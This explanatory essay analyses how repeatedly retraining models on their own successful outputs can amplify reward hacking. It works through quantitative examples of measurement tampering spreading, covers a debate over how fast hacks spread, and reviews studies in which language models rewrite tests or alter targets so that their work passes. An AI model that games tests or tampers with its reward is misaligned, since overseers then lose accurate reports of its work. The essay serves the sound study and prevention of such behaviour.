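probability of a = P(a) × Q(a)^k / Z

where P(a) is the original prior and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the same as conditioning the original prior on k independent successes in a row. Luck fades under this rule, because a gamble that wins one time in ten wins five times in a row only once in 100,000. Tampering that always works doesn't fade.

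The table shows the rule applied to the three-option example with a proportional success label. Tampering still has a measured return of 100 and a true value of −100.

| Rounds | Tampering | Average measured return | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the prior) | 1% | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 6.1% | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 27% | 34.3 | −20.0 |
| 3 | 67% | 70.7 | −64.2 |
| 5 | 98% | 98.6 | −98.3 |

A lower prior only delays this. If tampering began at one in a billion instead of 1%, it would pass 50% in the thirteenth round instead of the third.

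A modest target limits tampering better, but only if the steady option is perfectly reliable. With a target of 10, the steady option and tampering both always succeed, so their ratio stays at 80 to 1 and tampering never rises above about 1.2%. If the steady option failed 5% of the time, tampering would overtake it after 86 rounds of retraining.

The rule also matches the KL-penalized optimum described earlier, with ln Q(a) as the score and β equal to k, so each extra round has the same effect as weakening the penalty that keeps the model near its original prior.

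### Where the loop ends

Brun and Sun proved that repeatedly retraining on successes converges to the best policy among those that use only actions the first policy allowed, provided each update uses the true success rates, with no sampling error. Their theorem also assumes a finite number of situations and actions, well-defined average returns, and some chance of reward from every situation under the first policy. It covers tasks with many steps and random outcomes.

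For a language model, the restriction to allowed actions excludes very little, because the model gives almost every possible text some probability, however small.

"Best" here means best by the success label. With a proportional label, repeated retraining leads to the expected-return maximizer. With a return threshold, it leads to the policy most likely to reach the threshold, which may have a very low average return, as the gamble does. In the running example with a target of 40, tampering rises from 1% to 34% after one round, 84% after two and 98% after three.

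The same thing happens over two steps in the machine-repair example. After twelve rounds of retraining on successful repairs, the agent tries the risky procedure at the first step 99% of the time and always tries again after a failure. Like the maximizer, it destroys the machine in nearly 25% of episodes, compared with 13.5% for an agent that re-conditions freely on the original prior.

Repeated retraining also corrects excessive caution. In the earlier example of two slot machine arms that win 90% and 10% of the time, one round of conditioning left the agent choosing the bad arm half the time. Each round multiplies the odds of choosing the good arm by nine, so after three rounds the agent chooses it 98.8% of the time.

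Convergence can be slow when the options are similar. On Russo's two arms, which succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505, the odds of choosing the better arm grow by a factor of only 1.02 each round, so it takes about 230 rounds to choose it 99% of the time. The chi-squared divergence in any round is at most about 0.0001, so an operator who checked only the change from one round to the next would see almost no change.

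For a single decision, Brun and Sun showed that the average return comes within ε of the best possible after at most

ln((1 − D) / (D × ε)) / ln E

rounds, where D is the prior probability of the best action and E is its return divided by that of the second-best. On Russo's arms, putting 99% on the better arm leaves a shortfall of 0.0001. The formula allows 461 rounds for this, about twice the number needed. The prior appears only inside a logarithm, which is why making a dangerous action far rarer buys so few extra rounds.

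In multi-step tasks where later rewards count for less, the bound grows like 1/ε^p, where p can be very large. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10% and the best first action in every situation is worth at least 0.5 under the first policy. The simplest version of the bound has an exponent of about 98, so it guarantees nothing useful about speed. Brun and Sun note that the method may converge much faster on typical problems. They also see slowness as partly an advantage because it avoids sudden changes in behaviour.

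Real training uses a limited number of episodes, so the loop can settle on the worse option. Russo warned that progress could stall if the policy collapses too early. If an operator collects only 100 episodes a round from the two arms and the model exactly copies the proportions among the successes, chance will eventually eliminate one arm. By a standard approximation from population genetics, this will be the better arm about 27% of the time.

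### The link to policy gradients

The loop is closely related to ordinary reinforcement learning. A *policy-gradient* method runs the current policy, estimates which small change to the model's parameters would raise the average reward most, and makes that change. REINFORCE is the simplest method of this kind.

Imitating successful episodes changes the parameters in the direction that makes the actions in those episodes more likely. Let R be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let g be the direction that makes an episode's actions more likely. Successful episodes are a fraction P(S) of the total, so

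average of g over successes = average of R × g over all episodes / P(S)

The average of R × g is the policy gradient. Russo showed that the first imitation step therefore points in the same direction as a REINFORCE step, and is larger when success is rare. If the developer collects new episodes after every step, the procedure is REINFORCE with a different step size. If the developer instead takes many steps on the same episodes, the later steps no longer follow the policy gradient and move the model toward the conditioned version of the policy that produced the data.

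Retraining removes the limit only because the training samples are selected for success. In a comment on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Korbak pointed out that a model trained on its own samples without any reward should not change on average, because the updates cancel out.

Marks had proposed the loop in that post as an alternative to policy-gradient training, which he expected to ruin the safety advantages of a predictor. Russo's result makes the contrast less sharp, because success-based retraining and policy gradients can lead to the same outcome and differ mainly in how often the data change. Long gaps between batches give people time to inspect the model, which helps only if they do so.

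### How quickly a new hack would spread

Marks's version starts with a Decision Transformer trained on episodes performed by people. The agent then acts, adds its own episodes to the data and continues training. Marks preferred to set the target at a percentile of recent scores, such as the 95th, so that it would rise as scores improved. He accepted that the agent might eventually treat *reward hacking* (exploiting a flaw in the reward measurement) as normal behaviour, but he expected each new hack to spread slowly enough for people to notice and penalize it.

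Gwern, a writer on AI, disagreed in the comments. A model that learns how its environment works might need only one example of a hack to change its whole strategy, just as a rat that reasons about a maze can switch routes after finding food just once in a new place. Larger models also seem to do more planning internally, and they could learn about a hack from text without trying it.

Marks replied with an example in which the model has stored 10,000 episodes, one of which contains a hack with an enormous score, and the operator asks for a score in the top 5%. The top 5% contains 500 episodes, and 499 of them contain no hack. A model that always hacked would predict those 499 very badly, so training should make hacking only slightly more likely.

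Gwern answered that one extreme score could change the model's estimate of the range of possible scores. If one episode scored 10,000 after earlier scores close to 100, the model might place the top 5% far above its earlier targets. An agent that falls behind its target might also "go for broke" and use the hack to catch up. Marks objected that the program calculates the target from stored episodes, so the model doesn't have to estimate it. Training also teaches the model to imitate the behavior in past episodes with a given score, not to search for whatever would achieve that score.

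They disagree about what the trained network does. Marks is right about the first update if the network reproduces the frequencies in its data, but one example could matter much more if it generalizes as a planner would. Real networks do some of both. For example, the Decision Transformer does more than reproduce frequencies when given Seaquest targets above any score in its data.

Even on Marks's account, the hack spreads slowly only at first. Suppose each round replaces all 10,000 episodes and the hack always scores in the top 5%. The first hack makes up 1/500 of the selected episodes, so the next batch contains about 20 hacks. The batch after that contains 400, the next 8,000, and then every episode is a hack. People have a good chance to intervene early, since the 20 hacks are all among the 500 highest-scoring episodes, but they have only two or three rounds to do so.

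The "go for broke" objection doesn't require a planner either, because an agent that pursues its remaining target after bad luck will choose a hack if nothing else in the data can reach that target. If an operator asks directly for a score of 10,000, the hack is the only example to imitate, so both accounts predict that the agent will hack at once.

Marks suggested keeping a fixed share of human episodes in the data, perhaps half. This would help only to a limited extent, because the success condition still selects from the mixture. In the running example with a proportional label, tampering would level off at about 82% instead of approaching 100%. With a target of 40, tampering would reach 81% after two rounds, compared with 84% without the human episodes.

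### Tests of the spread

Marks proposed training the online agent in gridworlds, small simulated rooms designed to expose safety problems, and recording whether bad behaviour appeared suddenly or gradually. Marks also proposed repeating a well-known text-summarization experiment with a fixed reward model, and testing whether the agent would discover a trick for unlimited points in the Atari game Q*bert.

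Çağatan and Zhao (2026) report an experiment close to the first proposal in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They converted a standard set of gridworlds to text and trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them. Training raised the reward the models could observe but did not improve a hidden score for safe behaviour, and sometimes lowered it. The models settled early on strategies that brought some reward and stopped exploring before they found the safe one.

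The experiments don't settle Marks's question, because they used ordinary reinforcement learning instead of his scheme. They also tested the tomato-watering room, which Marks had singled out, only on models without this training. In that room, GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4. The prompts did not explain the task, so confusion may account for some of the bad scores. In a boat-racing room, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22.

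Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, directly measured how fast hacking spreads during training. They collected 325 training runs in which language models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters solved programming problems and could cheat on the tests. For each run, they recorded the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. A model that hacked more often at the start did not always reach this point sooner, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times.

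More attempts per problem made the takeover happen earlier, probably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack. Starting with easy problems also made it happen earlier in Deng and colleagues' tests. They built a simulator from a few small runs and used it to choose better orders for the problems. These orders delayed the takeover by 96.6% on average compared with four simpler orders, and the models also wrote slightly more correct code before it happened.

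In their simulator, reinforcing a hack on one problem makes hacking more likely on others, which doesn't happen under exact conditioning. This supports Gwern's view that a network generalizes from individual examples. But hacks took many steps to become dominant, so it may still be possible to catch them early, as Marks hopes. The runs used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same problem, so the timing could differ when a model only imitates its successes.

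### Filtered training in practice

Russo's examples of the loop in language models include Meta's Llama models, which learned from their own highly rated answers, and STaR, which trains a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1's developers used a similar step to stabilize reinforcement learning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that discarding wrong answers and training on the rest often performs nearly as well as stronger reinforcement learning methods.

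Robotics companies use a more refined version. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a system from the company Physical Intelligence that repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts a task. People label the outcome and sometimes take control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns from all the data to predict how far the robot is from success in each situation.
3. The robot's policy trains on all the data, with a label on each action that shows whether it turned out better than the second network expected.

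At run time, the operator asks for actions with the better-than-expected label. This is still success conditioning, but success is measured against what was likely in that situation. A good action can therefore get the label even if the episode later failed, so the policy learns from failed episodes as well as successful ones. Luck can still affect the labels, because they depend partly on what happened just after the action.

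On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that collecting data in batches lets engineers test each new policy on the robot before the next round. The engineers could also look for new hacks between rounds.

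### What models learn from filtered successes

A filter that keeps every success also keeps the hacks that count as successes. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested how much this matters with an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one for the solution and one for the test that checks it. A model could solve the puzzle or hack it by changing the numbers or rewriting the test.

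Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks. Since nearly all the attempts passed, the filter could hardly have raised that share. Smaller models trained on the filtered attempts almost never hacked at first. But when the researchers then applied reinforcement learning, with passing the test as the main reward, two of the models hacked in 80–90% of attempts at their peak and in over 96% in the final evaluation.

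Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. To test whether hacks in the training data caused the difference, Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 2,000 attempts containing 5%, 10% or 20% hacks. Hacking appeared latest with the 5% sets. The models also seem to have copied the hacking method in their training data. One that had trained on o4-mini's attempts almost always rewrote the test, while one that had learned to hack by itself always changed the target number. However, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters hardly hacked.

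Hacks among the selected answers can also make a model worse at its real task. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), a model that had begun to learn hacks scored 19.6% on the true task. Further training on a random selection of its apparently correct answers lowered this to 15.9%. The paper's filter instead selects answers based on how each would change the model during training. Training on these answers improved true performance. Of the answers selected, 88% also passed tests designed to expose hacks, compared with 71% for a rival filter.

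If known hacks are removed by redefining success as "high reward and no detected hack", an undetected hack still succeeds every time, and each round of retraining makes it more common. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that in six toy environments, filtering out the hacks that a monitor could detect left the model still hacking, but almost exclusively in undetectable ways. The paper's alternative lets the model learn the hacks in a separate set of parameters and then deletes those parameters. In one experiment, the model used one kind of hack in up to 38% of its attempts before the deletion, and hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero afterwards.

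Retraining may increase reward hacking even when a perfect filter removes every hacked solution. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test. With a prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests at any cost, the model wrote special code for particular tests 28% of the time. The researchers kept only honest solutions, checked them with another model and by hand, and trained GPT-4o-mini on them without that prompt. The trained model hacked significantly more often than it had before training.

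The reasoning that came with the honest solutions probably explains this. Half of it mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them, so the training taught the model to think about passing tests even when nobody had asked it to. Commenters suggested checking this explanation by training on the final code alone. The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often.

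When Azarbal and colleagues left the prompt that encouraged hacking in place during training, hacking fell, as exact conditioning would predict. The increase came from sampling answers with the prompt and then training without it. The filter removed bad answers but kept reasoning that would have been much rarer without the prompt, and training made that reasoning part of the model's ordinary behaviour. Developers could cause the same effect by accident if they use a special prompt to collect better answers and then train without it.
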